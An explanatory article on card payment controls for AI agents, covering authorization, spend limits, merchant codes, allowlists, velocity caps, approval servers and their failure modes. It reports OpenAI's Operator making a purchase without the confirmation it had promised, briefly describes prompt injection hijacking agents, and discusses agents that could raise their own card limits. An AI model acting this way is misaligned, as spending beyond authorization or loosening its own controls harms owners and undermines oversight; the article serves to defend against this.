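# Card payment controls for AI agents: spend limits, merchant category codes, merchant allowlists and velocity caps

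## How a card payment is approved, and where a rule can refuse it

Card payment controls are rules that a card network, or the bank or programme that issued a card, applies to a payment before approving it. Companies use them to limit how much employees can spend on company cards, and where. In 2026 several card providers began to sell the same controls for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as shopping, booking travel or paying suppliers without a person taking each step. An agent can buy the wrong thing, buy from the wrong seller, or pay for the same order many times. The controls run outside the agent's software, so they still apply when that software goes wrong.

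In an early case, from February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search them, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. According to Fowler's column, Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved its search to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer and learned a few minutes later, from a credit card app alert, that Operator had made a purchase. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the charge as $31.43. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before buying anything, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

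The confirmation step was part of the agent and failed with it. The card's issuer approved the payment because it saw only a modest charge from a grocery delivery service, which gave it little reason to refuse. A $20 limit on the card would have stopped the order, but a rule restricting the card to grocery sellers probably would not have. Whether a rule can stop a payment depends on who handles the payment and what each of them knows about it.

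### From the merchant to the issuer and back

An ordinary card payment involves a cardholder, a merchant, two banks and a network. The issuer is the bank or programme that issued the card. The acquirer is the merchant's bank or processor. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and sets the rules both must follow. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper based on a meeting with Mastercard officials, explains that Mastercard neither issues cards nor contracts directly with merchants. Acquirers bring merchants into the network and are responsible for them. An issuer deciding on a payment therefore usually has no direct dealings with the merchant and relies on the acquirer's description of it.

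Suppose an agent orders $75 of supplies online and enters a card number, expiry date and security code at the checkout. The merchant passes these to its acquirer, which sends a request through the network to the issuer. The request and the answer to it are together called the authorization. FDIC's *Merchant Processing* (2007), a manual for US bank examiners, describes the same route. Automated checks along the way test whether the card is valid, and whether the account is open, in good standing and has enough money or credit for the purchase. Fraud checks run at several points. The answer returns to the merchant within seconds. According to Mastercard, its own part of the process averaged 130 milliseconds in 2012.

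When the issuer approves the payment, it places a hold on $75, but no money moves yet. The hold lasts until the merchant claims the money, cancels the request or lets it lapse. The merchant collects its approved payments in a batch, which it typically sends to the acquirer at least once a day. The acquirer submits them for clearing, in which the network sorts the payments by issuer and sends each issuer the details it needs to charge its cardholders. The network uses the same data to calculate what each issuer owes and what each acquirer is due. Settlement is the transfer of that money between the banks.

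Outside Europe, a single message both authorizes and clears a payment when the cardholder enters a PIN, according to Herbst-Murphy. An agent at an online checkout normally supplies a security code instead of a PIN, so separate messages authorize and clear its purchases.

The amount a merchant charges can differ from the amount the issuer authorized. Stripe runs card programmes for other businesses, and its guide to agent cards, *Issuing for agents*, says that a purchase usually settles one or two days after the authorization. It gives an example in which a merchant with approval for $75 charges $92. The issuer generally cannot refuse the larger charge. Under the Mastercard rules that Herbst-Murphy describes, an issuer must honour an authorized payment that enters clearing on time, and Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* states that a merchant's claim on an approved authorization always succeeds.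 Stripe's *The Transaction object* notes that acquirers can also force some charges through without authorization, so no authorization rule is applied to them.

A rule can therefore prevent a payment only at authorization. After that, the owner has to get the money back through a refund from the merchant or a dispute, which is a formal claim made through the card network. An agent's mistake is hard to dispute. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) warns that a bank will probably treat the owner as having authorized whatever the agent bought, even if it was the wrong item.

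### What the authorization message carries

Stripe's *The Authorization object* shows a sample request, as seen from the issuer's side, for a $3.82 payment. The request gives the amount and currency, and the merchant's name, city, state, postcode and country. It also includes a merchant ID, which the acquirer assigns, and a merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business. The MCC here is 5734, for computer software stores. The sample also includes the results of checks on the card details. The issuer's side refuses this payment because the security code does not match.

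The message can also identify the acquirer by a network-assigned number, though Stripe cautions developers that the network sometimes omits it. The time of the request and its setting (an online shop, a physical till or a cash machine) are also known. Mastercard's *InControlRule Spend Controls*, the technical reference for its business card rules, describes controls based on nearly all of this information, including the country and the hour.

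The message normally doesn't list the items being bought. Enfuce's *Purchase details* says that a normal card transaction "lacks detailed data about what was bought". Enfuce processes payments for card issuers and sells a service that adds receipt lines afterwards. In Stripe's system, item details are part of the record made at clearing, after the payment is approved, and the merchant can choose whether to supply them. For Fowler's order, the issuer would have received the total, the seller's name and location, and a category code. Any other Instacart order at the same price would have looked identical to the issuer.

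US cards that draw on health savings or flexible spending accounts are an exception. Tax rules reserve these accounts for certain expenses, and Herbst-Murphy reports that specialized systems for the cards apply extra authorization criteria to verify that a purchase qualifies. It is therefore technically possible to check what someone is buying before approving the payment, but a general-purpose card given to an agent does not come with the specialized systems this requires.

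The merchant's message also doesn't include what the owner asked the agent to do. Stripe partly addresses this by letting a business attach notes to a card when creating it, and it includes those notes when it asks the business whether to approve a payment. In Stripe's example, a $99 charge from a seller called Acme Supplies appears next to the agent's name, the number of the customer order the agent is working on, and a label for the one merchant it should be paying. The notes come from the card's owner and are only as accurate as the owner's records.

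Four controls make up most of what providers offer for agents. Each uses a small part of the message, and some also use a running total or count that the enforcing party keeps.

| Control | The rule in one line | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Spend limit | A ceiling on money, for one authorization or summed over a period | Amount and currency, plus a running total for limits over a period |
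| MCC restriction | The card works only at listed kinds of business, or everywhere except at them | Merchant category code |
| Merchant allowlist | The card works only at listed merchants | Merchant ID with acquirer ID, or the merchant's name |
| Velocity cap | A ceiling on the number of transactions in a period | A running count and the time |

Vendors use different names for these controls. Mastercard's "velocity control", for example, can limit the number of authorizations in a period, their total value, or both, so it covers part of the spend limit in the table.

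### Where a rule can refuse the payment

Several parties handle the request before approval, and a rule can stop it on the network, at the issuer or the issuer's processor, or on the cardholder's server.

Visa has published the sequence for rules on its network. Visa sells a service called Visa B2B Payment Controls to banks that issue cards to businesses and governments, and financial technology companies can use it on a bank's behalf. The steps are as follows:

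1. A business owner or administrator chooses the rules for a card in an online portal.
2. The portal sends the rules to Visa, which applies them at VisaNet, its processing network.
3. Someone uses the card, in person or online.
4. The merchant processes the payment, and the authorization request travels to VisaNet.
5. VisaNet looks for rules on that account and tests the request against them.
6. If the request meets the criteria for a block, VisaNet declines it. If the request complies with the rules, VisaNet passes it to the issuer.
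7. The issuer makes its own decision.
8. The issuer returns its answer to VisaNet.

If VisaNet blocks a payment, the request stops at step six, so the issuer has no chance to approve it. The issuer can still refuse a payment that VisaNet lets through, for lack of funds or on suspicion of fraud.

Visa's rules can limit payments by amount, merchant group, location, sales channel and time, on plastic or virtual cards. Visa also offers a generative AI tool that recommends rules based on a user's description of what the card is for, and the user can adjust and approve them before they take effect. This may save effort, but someone still has to notice if a suggested rule is too loose. The service is for commercial cards, so it doesn't help with a shopper's personal card.

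Rules at the issuer's end apply once the network has passed the request on. Many issuers leave these checks to a processor. According to Stripe's documentation, Stripe first checks that the account behind the card has sufficient funds, that the card is active, and that the payment satisfies the spending controls the business has set. It refuses the payment immediately if any of these checks fails.

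If the payment passes, Stripe can then ask the business to approve it. Stripe sends a live approval request with the payment's details to a server that the business runs, and the server replies yes or no. The business can program the server to apply any test, such as whether the merchant matches the agent's current task or whether the price fits the order. By default, the server has two seconds to reply. If no reply arrives in time, Stripe follows a setting that the business chose beforehand. If that setting is "approve", payments can go through without this check whenever the server is slow or down. If the business never set up a server, Stripe sends no live request and approves any payment that it has no reason of its own to decline.

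Stripe can also time out or make an error when replying to the card network. The network may then decide in Stripe's place, using fallback settings that some card programmes have configured, and can approve a payment that Stripe declined. Stripe tells businesses to treat such a payment as approved and warns that the merchant may still collect the money, even though Stripe has not put any on hold. Stripe does not say how often this happens, but it is presumably rare.

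Only some of these rules run on the card network, although people often call them all "network-level". Visa enforces the rules stored at VisaNet, while the issuer or its processor enforces spending controls like Stripe's. With a live approval request, the cardholder's own server makes the decision and the processor carries it out. In each case the refusal takes effect outside the agent's software, on an authorization that the agent cannot edit, so the broad use of the term is partly apt. It fits the live request least well, because the server could belong to the same system as the agent, and an error in one might then affect the other.

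### Virtual cards, single-use cards and the agent cards of 2026

Rules apply to a particular card, so it matters which card the agent has. Operator was using cards that Fowler had saved for personal shopping, so any limit tight enough to contain the agent would also have restricted Fowler's own purchases. A virtual card avoids this. It is a number, an expiry date and a security code without a physical card, and the issuer can set separate rules for it and cancel it without affecting the customer's other cards. A single-use card is a virtual card that stops working after one purchase. Neither the agent nor a thief who finds the number later can use it again, but the agent can still make the wrong first purchase.

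Stripe sells agent cards in two forms. With Issuing for agents, a business creates a card for each agent or for a single task and chooses its rules. In one of Stripe's examples, a travel-booking agent's card works only at airlines and hotels. In another, the card is limited to $100 per authorization and $1,000 per month.

*Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill's April 2026 launch announcement for Stripe, describes the consumer product, a wallet for agents in Stripe's checkout service, Link. The agent submits a spend request explaining what it wants to buy, and the owner reviews it on the web or in the Link app. If the owner approves, Link gives the agent a one-time-use card or a Shared Payment Token, which is a payment credential for a particular seller. Either can be limited by amount, currency and merchant, and the agent never receives the owner's card details. At launch every request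 needed the owner's approval, but Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking.

Under such an arrangement, Fowler would have had to approve the egg order before the agent had any card number to enter. Operator was also supposed to ask first, but that safeguard relied on the agent itself to do so. The arrangement would still have protected Fowler only if the agent could not use the cards saved at Instacart.

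Meta has since adopted the Link wallet for Muse, its personal agent. Stripe says Muse can pay through Link directly at the more than one million businesses that accept it, and that elsewhere Link issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase. The customer approves each total in the chat. Yang reported in October 2026, in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, that Stripe had taken a leading position in how shopping agents pay. Visa and Mastercard have their own credential, the agent token, which is a substitute card number for use by one agent.

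Mercury, a financial technology company for businesses, launched its version in August 2026. Mercury's *Agent cards* describes a virtual card that works online wherever merchants accept Mastercard. A person creates the card in Mercury's app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can then fetch the card number, expiry date and security code and pay without further approval. It cannot raise the limit, unfreeze the card or fetch the details of cards that haven't been assigned to it. Mercury holds the customer responsible for what the agent buys, much as a company is responsible for an employee's purchases on a corporate card. Mercury also notes that once the agent has fetched the card details, their safety depends on the agent and the company that supplies the AI.

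Accounts of Mercury's controls differ slightly. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), a trade press report on the launch, says that the company using the card also controls the eligible merchants and spending categories. Mercury's own help page lists only limits over a period, and Mercury says there that more granular capabilities will come later. The help page is the safer guide, and if it is right, a Mercury agent card can cap a loss but cannot restrict the agent to particular sellers.

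Ramp, Corpay and Sunrate have also entered the market, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). The products differ in who can create a card. Mercury lets only people create agent cards, citing the risk that an agent could make a large number of them and spend on all of them at once. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* that approved agents create Corpay virtual cards themselves, within the controls that the company already uses for such cards. Stripe also lets an agent create cards if the business has given it access. With ten cards limited to $500 each, an agent can spend $5,000, so a business that lets its agents create cards needs a limit that spans all of them. Stripe provides one by allowing spending controls on the cardholder as well as on the individual card.

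## Rules inside the agent's software and rules outside it

A business can also put spending rules in the agent's prompt, its tools or the software around it, where they apply before the agent attempts a payment. Together, these rules are the agent's application-layer policy. They can use information the issuer never receives, chiefly the task and the contents of the basket. For Fowler's egg order, software around the agent could have compared the basket, including delivery fees, with his request for the cheapest dozen eggs.

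Rules inside the agent's software take four main forms: an instruction in the prompt, a check in the payment tool, a budget counter and a human approval step.

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction such as "spend no more than $1,000" is the easiest rule to write. It can cover anything words can describe, including the brand, the delivery date and the reason for the purchase. But the model has to interpret the instruction, and nothing else stops the payment if the model gets it wrong.

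*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes a user who asked a browser agent to find the best-rated combination of seven furnishings for a new apartment within $1,000. The agent picked items one by one until it went over budget, then stopped, leaving some items unchosen and passing over cheaper products that would have fitted the budget. A $1,000 card limit would have declined the over-budget purchase but could not have helped the agent find a better combination.

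Agents still struggle with shopping tasks that set a budget. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 11 agents in 22 configurations on 291 tasks, each of which required the agent to fill a basket within a budget using coupons. The best configuration succeeded on 61.2% of them. That score covers the whole task, so it does not measure overspending alone.

Text from other people can also override an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in a web page, message or tool result, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide to connecting agents to a Stripe account, warns of this risk when an agent also uses other companies' tools.

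### Checks in the payment tool

A check in the payment tool is ordinary code that tests the agent's payment request before any money moves. It can examine each item in the basket as well as the amount and the recipient, and it applies the same test even when persuasive text has misled the model.

*APort Vault* (2026) tested this kind of policy check, which runs outside the model. The benchmark replayed attackers' messages to models that could request money transfers, with and without the check. The models requested transfers at the same rate either way, but at three of the test's levels the check let through no unpermitted transfers in 69,297 evaluations.

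At another level, the policy allowed transfers to any recipient, and the check approved 1,912 of 1,928 transfer requests. It refused the other 16 for breaking rules on amounts and limits. In tests with single-message attacks, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 226 payments with the check and 224 without it. A check in code gives little protection if the policy it enforces is loose.

The way policies combine also matters. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, runs eight checks under each policy, such as the amount, the time of day and whether the agent has paid under that policy before. If an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If an owner with a general $500 policy adds a $100 policy for one supplier, the agent could therefore still pay that supplier $500. With Stripe's card limits, by contrast, the stricter of two overlapping limits applies, according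 to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*.

A check in the payment tool covers only payments that go through the tool. An agent that has the card number can type it into any checkout page, which bypasses the check. The owner can close this gap by keeping the number from the agent or by setting limits on the card itself.

### Budget counters and the evidence from *Token Budgets*

A budget counter keeps a running total and refuses payments that would exceed a limit. *APEX* (2026) tested one in software that lets agents pay for online services. The counter cut spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with the same system without a policy. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the software blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. A counter cannot distinguish wasteful requests from useful ones, so part of the saving may come from useful work that was left undone.

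Some agent software has no counter to track spending, and some counters fail. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues public reports of agents overrunning their budgets. The overruns were on bills for using AI models, not purchases from merchants, but they are still relevant because software that buys goods can keep its running total in the same way.

Khan selected 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. All had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, and each either offered a budget setting or already had a report of runaway costs. Keyword searches found 167 candidate reports, and Khan kept the 110 that documented a loss, described a specific cause or included an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers. Khan classed 63 of these as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget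 feature and five as borderline.

A second rater relabelled the reports without seeing the original labels. The two raters agreed on about 89% of them, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.837. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The raters sorted reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests, but Khan counted the 63 confirmed incidents in a separate grouping, so the kappa does not directly validate that count.

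The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44 across eight categories, which Khan calls exploratory. Retry loops were the largest category, with 27 of the 110 reports. Another 12 reports involved software without a proper budget limit, and 11 involved an agent handing work to several other agents at once.

The catalogue gives no estimate of how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported such problems, and did not count the agents that stayed within budget. The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Khan found no case of anyone preventing an overrun before a user had paid for it, but people rarely report losses that were prevented.

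Khan also reproduced the delegation fault in an experiment. Three sub-agents worked at the same time under a shared budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one model call costing 23 units. The program checked the budget before each call but recorded the cost only afterwards. All three sub-agents passed the check before any cost was recorded, so they spent a total of 69 units. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the timing of simultaneous steps. With no lock on the counter, spending exceeded the budget in all 30 runs.

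A lock prevents the race by letting only one sub-agent check the budget at a time and reserving the expected cost before the call begins. Khan tested two locked counters, one written in Python and one in Rust, and the sub-agents never exceeded the budget in 30 runs with each. Splitting the budget among the sub-agents beforehand also worked.

With the lock in place, the Python counter reserved 31 units for each 23-unit call, so it let one sub-agent proceed and blocked the other two, although the budget could have covered two calls. A purchasing agent can usually reserve a more accurate amount, since the checkout page shows the total before payment.

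Khan ran the models at a setting that makes their output nearly identical each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one repeated demonstration than to 30 independent trials. They show that the race occurs under these conditions, but how often it affects working agents is unknown.

Other common safeguards failed in a separate experiment. Limits on the number of steps did not track spending, which in the worst case reached nearly 14 times the cap. Tools that checked the cost after each call let one call too many through. This is a bigger problem for purchases than for model calls, which may cost pennies, because the extra call places a whole unwanted order.

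Tracking spending at the card level instead of in the agent's software does not guarantee an up-to-date total either. Stripe warns that its spending totals can lag by up to 30 seconds.

### Human approval

A person who approves each purchase can notice problems that no rule covers, but this protection depends partly on where the approval step runs. Operator's confirmation step ran inside the agent, and the agent bought Fowler's eggs without asking him to confirm.

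Stripe enforces some approvals itself. When an agent connected through a person's Stripe login tries to issue a refund or send money, Stripe can hold the request until that person approves it in Stripe's dashboard. This works separately from any approval setting in the agent's own application. After approval, the agent receives a token and has to retry the request. A request that nobody approves expires after 24 hours.

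An owner who approves a purchase may still be relying on the agent's account of it. Link's spend request, for example, includes the agent's explanation of the purchase. If the agent has misread a product page, the explanation may repeat the mistake, and the owner could approve the purchase in good faith.

People also approve payments less often as agents gain autonomy. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes supervised agents, for which people approve exceptions; delegated agents, whose work people review periodically; and fully autonomous agents, for which people set only the goals and constraints. When no one checks each payment, the automatic rules have to catch the errors.

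### Four tests of independence

A rule outside the agent is most useful when the fault that causes a bad purchase cannot also disable or mislead the rule. Four tests help to establish this:

- Separate code: the rule still works when the agent's software crashes or misbehaves.
- Separate input data: the rule uses facts that the agent did not supply and cannot alter.
- Separate credentials: the agent's passwords and keys do not give access to the system that holds the rule.
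- Separate authority: neither the agent nor anything under its control can loosen the rule without someone else's agreement.

An agent with its own credentials may still have permission to raise its spending limit, so its permissions need to be tested separately.

| Arrangement | Separate code | Separate data | Separate credentials | Separate authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend limit at the issuer; agent has only the card details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
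| Spend limit at the issuer; agent can also raise it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Live approval server run by the agent's application | No | Partly | Often not | Often not |
| Human approval in a separate app | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

A Mercury agent card fits the first row because the agent cannot raise the card's limit and the merchant supplies the amount counted against it.

### Agents that can create cards or raise limits

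Stripe can let agents create cards, and whether a spending limit restrains an agent depends on the permissions the owner grants. Businesses can change a card's controls at any time, and Stripe suggests in its guide that software track spending and adjust the limit when the total passes a threshold such as 80%. The sample command lowers a monthly limit from $500 to $400, but the same command with a larger number would raise it, so an agent that can run the command can remove its own restriction. A limit across all of the agent's cards would not help if the agent could change that too.

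The owner can prevent this by restricting the agent's API key, the secret string that a program uses to identify itself to Stripe. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that anyone with a full secret key can do anything in the account, while a restricted key allows only the actions its owner selected. Stripe announced that from December 2026 its MCP server, which connects agents to Stripe accounts, would stop accepting full-access keys and restricted keys that the owner has not tagged as belonging to an agent.

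Approval rules require a designated person to agree to sensitive actions taken with agent-tagged keys. Stripe's *API keys* describes default rules that cover payouts, refunds and account configuration changes. But the list of supported actions in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* includes neither creating a card nor changing its limit. An owner who wants a card limit independent of the agent should therefore not give the agent's key permission to edit cards, since an approval rule may not catch a change to the limit.

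The approval rules separate authority well for the actions they cover. Nobody can approve their own request, and the owner can require approval for changes to the rules. *AESP* goes further and requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions. According to Lithic's *Class AuthRule*, users cannot modify or delete the rules managed by Lithic, another card processor.

### Approval servers run by the same application

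A live approval server that belongs to the agent's application is not separate code, and its data is only partly separate. The merchant's name and the amount arrive through the card network, but the server has to compare them with a record that the agent may have written. If the agent chooses the wrong supplier and records that supplier in the order, the names match and the server approves the charge. The check would be stronger if the business recorded the permitted supplier and price before the agent started and stored them where the agent could not edit them.

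Lithic's *Auth Stream Access (ASA)* recommends running custom rules on Lithic's own systems where possible. Lithic recommends this for reliability, but it also separates the rules' code from the agent's application. The business still writes the rules, so it needs to deny the agent permission to change them.

Even a faulty server cannot approve a payment that Stripe's own card controls have refused, since Stripe applies those first.

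### When the approval server doesn't answer

Card networks need an answer quickly, so processors wait only briefly for a customer's server to respond. Stripe's default is two seconds, and Slash's *Authorization webhook overview* gives a default of 1.5. Airwallex allows 2.5 seconds, Marqeta three and Lithic six. Increase's *Real-Time Decisions* gives a four-second deadline.

Lithic then declines the payment, while Stripe, Slash and Airwallex follow a fallback that the customer has configured. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* also describes Autopilot, a preview feature that applies preset rules when the server is down or sends an invalid reply. Marqeta's *Commando Mode* describes a similar backup, with a manual setting that Marqeta says approves all transactions.

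A fallback that approves payments when the approval server doesn't respond in time can remove the check when the owner most needs it. An agent stuck in a loop might send so many payments that the server slows down and misses the two-second deadline. Stripe would then approve charges that the server might have refused, provided they met the card's other rules. Declining payments by default is usually safer for an agent's card, although it also blocks legitimate purchases during an outage.

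The owner may not notice that the check has stopped working. Stripe advises businesses not to treat approved payments as evidence of a healthy server, because Autopilot can approve them during an error. The recorded reason for each decision shows whether the server failed to respond. A server that adds every request to a running total could also count one purchase twice, because Lithic's retries may occasionally send the same request again.

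### Updates that replace every rule

Visa's network rules run on Visa's own systems, but a careless update can remove them. In Visa B2B Payment Controls, the "Set Controls" command replaces a card's entire list of rules, according to Visa's developer guide. If a card has a monthly ceiling and a program sends only a new location rule, the card loses the ceiling almost immediately. The delete command removes every rule, and no command deletes just one.

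To avoid this, a program can retrieve the existing rules, add the new one and send back the full list. But if two programs retrieve the same list and each adds a different rule, the later update can erase the earlier one. Routing all updates through one program that handles them one at a time would prevent this. Khan's sub-agents overspent for much the same reason, each acting on a total that was about to change.

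An agent that can use this command can, in effect, remove every control on the card, so it should not have permission to use it, even if its task requires only a small change, such as adding a permitted location. The command can also update many cards at once, so one incomplete list could remove the spending ceilings from all of them.

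## Spend limits: ceilings on the amount

A spend limit can apply to each payment, to a day's or month's spending, or to the card's lifetime total. A stricter version allows only payments of an exact amount. Each type stops a different mistake, so an agent's card usually needs at least two.

### Four kinds of limit

A per-authorization limit applies to each payment separately and keeps no running total. If an agent orders 60 boxes of paper instead of six and the price comes to $900, a $150 limit stops the order, but it would allow six separate orders of $150. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules*, the network's rulebook for banks, also allow a merchant to bill the items in one purchase separately, so a basket of two $90 items could pass a $100 limit.

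A per-period limit refuses any payment that would push the total for the day, week or month over a set amount, so it catches small purchases that build up. An agent that mistakenly reorders $40 of supplies every day would never reach a $150 per-authorization limit, but a $500 monthly limit would refuse the thirteenth order.

A lifetime limit also keeps a total, but the total never resets. It suits a card created for one task. Mercoa's *Stripe Issuing*, a guide from an invoice payment software company, shows a program creating a virtual card for one invoice and setting its lifetime limit to the invoice amount. Once the supplier has charged that amount, the card can't be charged again. Cross River's *Velocity controls*, from a US bank that issues cards, combines a $500 daily limit with a $1,000 lifetime limit. A card with both limits could spend $500 on each of two days, and nothing after that.

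Lifetime limits are especially useful against subscriptions. Suppose an agent signs up for a free trial to finish a task. The seller may check the card with a $0 request, which no spend limit would block, and start charging a month later. The card's expiry date may not help, since Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards. A lifetime limit that the task has already used up would block that first charge.

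An exact-amount rule approves a payment only if it matches a listed figure. Visa gives an example that accepts $700, $800 or $900, and it has a separate rule for a range, such as $600 to $800. Unlike a ceiling, an exact-amount rule also refuses payments that are too small, so it can block seven unrelated $100 purchases that a $700 lifetime limit would allow. However, an exact-amount rule alone would let the agent pay the same $700 invoice twice. Mastercard suggests combining its range control with a limit on the number of payments, so that only one can go through.

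### Defaults and settings that leave gaps

Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day if the business sets no limit. It also caps each authorization at $10,000. Businesses cannot change this cap themselves, but Stripe's support staff can remove either default on request.

The $500 default covers only cards without a limit, so a business can easily remove it by accident. If the business adds only a $3,000 monthly limit, the agent can spend the full $3,000 on the first day. A limit on particular categories is riskier still, because Stripe notes that it does not restrict spending in other categories. One of Stripe's examples caps fast food at $40 a week. On that card, the agent could apparently spend up to $10,000 at a time on anything else.

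A limit of zero can also allow unlimited spending. Software that lowers a card's limit as the agent spends might eventually set it to zero to stop all purchases. In Lithic's *Spend Limits*, which describes that processor's older controls, a card limit of zero means no limit. Mastercard also treats a cumulative limit of zero as unlimited. In Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules*, which describes the newer controls, however, zero blocks every payment the rule covers. Freezing the card avoids the ambiguity.

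Businesses also need to check whether a limit applies to a card, a user or a whole account. Marqeta applies its limits to users, not individual cards, so a business that wants a separate limit for each agent would probably have to register each agent as a user. Stripe carries a card's limits over to its replacement, so replacing a card does not give an agent a new allowance. Lithic sets default account limits of $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month, but only for customers that do not use its live approval requests. A business that approves payments on its own server therefore needs another way to cap the whole account.

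### Charges that grow after approval

A spend limit applies only to the authorization, so the final charge can exceed it. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, hotels, airlines and car rental companies can collect payment up to 31 days after authorization, so a charge above the limit may appear weeks after the agent finishes its task.

Tips are a common reason that a final charge exceeds the approved amount. Toast, which makes payment systems for restaurants, explains in its help page *MasterCard* that US restaurants can add a tip of up to 20% after approval when a customer orders remotely with a Mastercard. An agent with a $50 limit could order a $50 lunch that ends up costing $60.

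Fuel pumps create a larger gap between the approved amount and the final charge because nobody knows the price until the driver has finished. Stripe receives a request for $1 and by default holds $100. Marqeta warns that a final charge above the approved amount may take spending past the limit. Few shopping agents will buy fuel, but many will buy in foreign currencies. Stripe converts the price at the network's daily rate when it places the hold, but the cost in the card's own currency is not final until the merchant collects the payment.

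Network rules narrow the gap for ordinary purchases. A merchant that marks a Mastercard authorization as final must clear exactly the approved amount. A merchant that does not yet know the total, such as a grocery seller that may need to make substitutions, can request approval for an estimate. Under guidance from Visa (2024), the estimate must be genuine and exclude tips.

If the estimate proves too low, the merchant can request more through an incremental authorization. Visa sets no maximum on the number or size of these requests. The issuer can refuse any of them, but a refusal does not cancel the amount already approved. In Stripe's example, a hotel gets approval for $100 and then requests $20 for room service. The second request lists only the $20, so a business that checks payments on its own server should add it to the first $100. Otherwise, the server could approve many small increments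 that add up to a large bill.

When a final charge exceeds the authorized amount, processors differ in whether the excess counts towards the spend limit. Stripe includes both authorizations and completed charges in its total. Cross River does not apply its limits to clearing messages, which carry the final amount. On a Cross River card with a $500 daily limit, an agent could order ten $50 meals that cost $60 each after tips. The owner would pay $600 while the counter still showed $500.

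Lithic confirms that spend limits cannot block the forced charges described earlier. A limit may also not apply when the issuer does not answer in time. Mastercard's stand-in service then approves or declines the charge for the issuer, using ceilings that must be at least as high as Mastercard's defaults. These ceilings could be higher than the limit on an agent's card.

The owner may be able to recover an excess through a dispute, which a business using Stripe must submit within 110 days of clearing.

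### Totals that lag behind spending

A limit over a period is only as accurate as its running total. Stripe's total can lag by up to 30 seconds, and the total at Highnote, another card processor, can lag by up to 15 seconds. Lithic calls its computation "eventually consistent", which means that the total will become correct but may be out of date when Lithic decides whether to approve a payment.

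Suppose eight copies of an agent each make a $100 purchase within a few seconds, using one card with a $500 daily limit and no earlier spending that day. If the processor checks each payment before any of the others has been added to the day's total, it approves all eight, and the agents spend $800.

The result is worse if the card already has $400 in charges that day. Each $100 payment then appears to bring the total to exactly $500, so all eight still pass and the true total reaches $1,200. Khan's sub-agents exceeded their shared budget in the same way.

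A limit per authorization does not depend on a running total, so the lag does not affect it. It also reduces how much agents can overspend because of the lag. Without one, the eight agents could each spend $500 on an unused card, for a total of $4,000.

Lithic describes overspending of this kind as an edge case. That is plausible for an agent that makes a few purchases a day, but several agents sharing a card, or one stuck in a loop, could send payments seconds apart. A business can add a second ceiling by keeping only a small balance in the account that funds the card. Stripe deducts each approved payment from this balance and declines payments it cannot cover. This works best if the balance funds only the agent's cards.

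### When the period starts and ends

Some daily limits reset at a fixed time (calendar windows), while others apply to spending over the previous 24 hours (rolling windows).

| Provider | Daily limit | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Resets at midnight UTC | Starts at midnight UTC |
| Lithic, newer rules | Resets at midnight US Eastern time | Resets on a chosen day of the month |
| Lithic, older limits | Previous 24 hours | Previous 25 days or so |
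| Cross River | Previous 24 hours | Calendar month or previous 30 days |

A calendar window lets an agent spend twice its limit around the reset. With a $500 daily limit on Stripe, an agent could spend $500 at 23:58 UTC and another $500 at 00:02. Both payments comply with the limit, but they total $1,000 in four minutes. In New York in winter, Stripe's reset falls at 7 p.m., so both payments would fall on the same local day. A rolling window would block the second payment because it would still count the first.

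Stripe's guide to agent cards says that limits apply over a "rolling period", which seems to conflict with the midnight reset in its spending controls documentation. The documentation is more specific, so owners should plan for a midnight reset.

Lithic's older monthly limit covers a rolling window of only about 25 days. An agent with a $1,000 limit could therefore spend $1,000 on 1 October and another $1,000 on 27 October, when the first purchase would no longer count toward the total. Lithic's newer rules let a business choose a rolling window from ten seconds to 31 days.

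GiveCard resets its limits at midnight Pacific time, and its *Velocity Spend Rules* describes calendar windows as more predictable and "far easier to explain to cardholders". An agent has less need for a simple explanation, and the double spending is a greater risk when software can make purchases at any hour. A rolling window is therefore usually the better choice for an agent's card if the processor offers one.

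### Refunds and cancelled payments

If an agent returns something it bought, whether the refund restores the card's allowance depends on the processor.

Lithic gives the example of a card with a $1,000 monthly limit under its older system. The cardholder spends $900 on day 1 and receives a full refund on day 5. On day 10, Lithic declines another $900 purchase because the refund has not reduced the total counted against the limit. For lifetime limits, Lithic subtracts refunds from the total once they have cleared.

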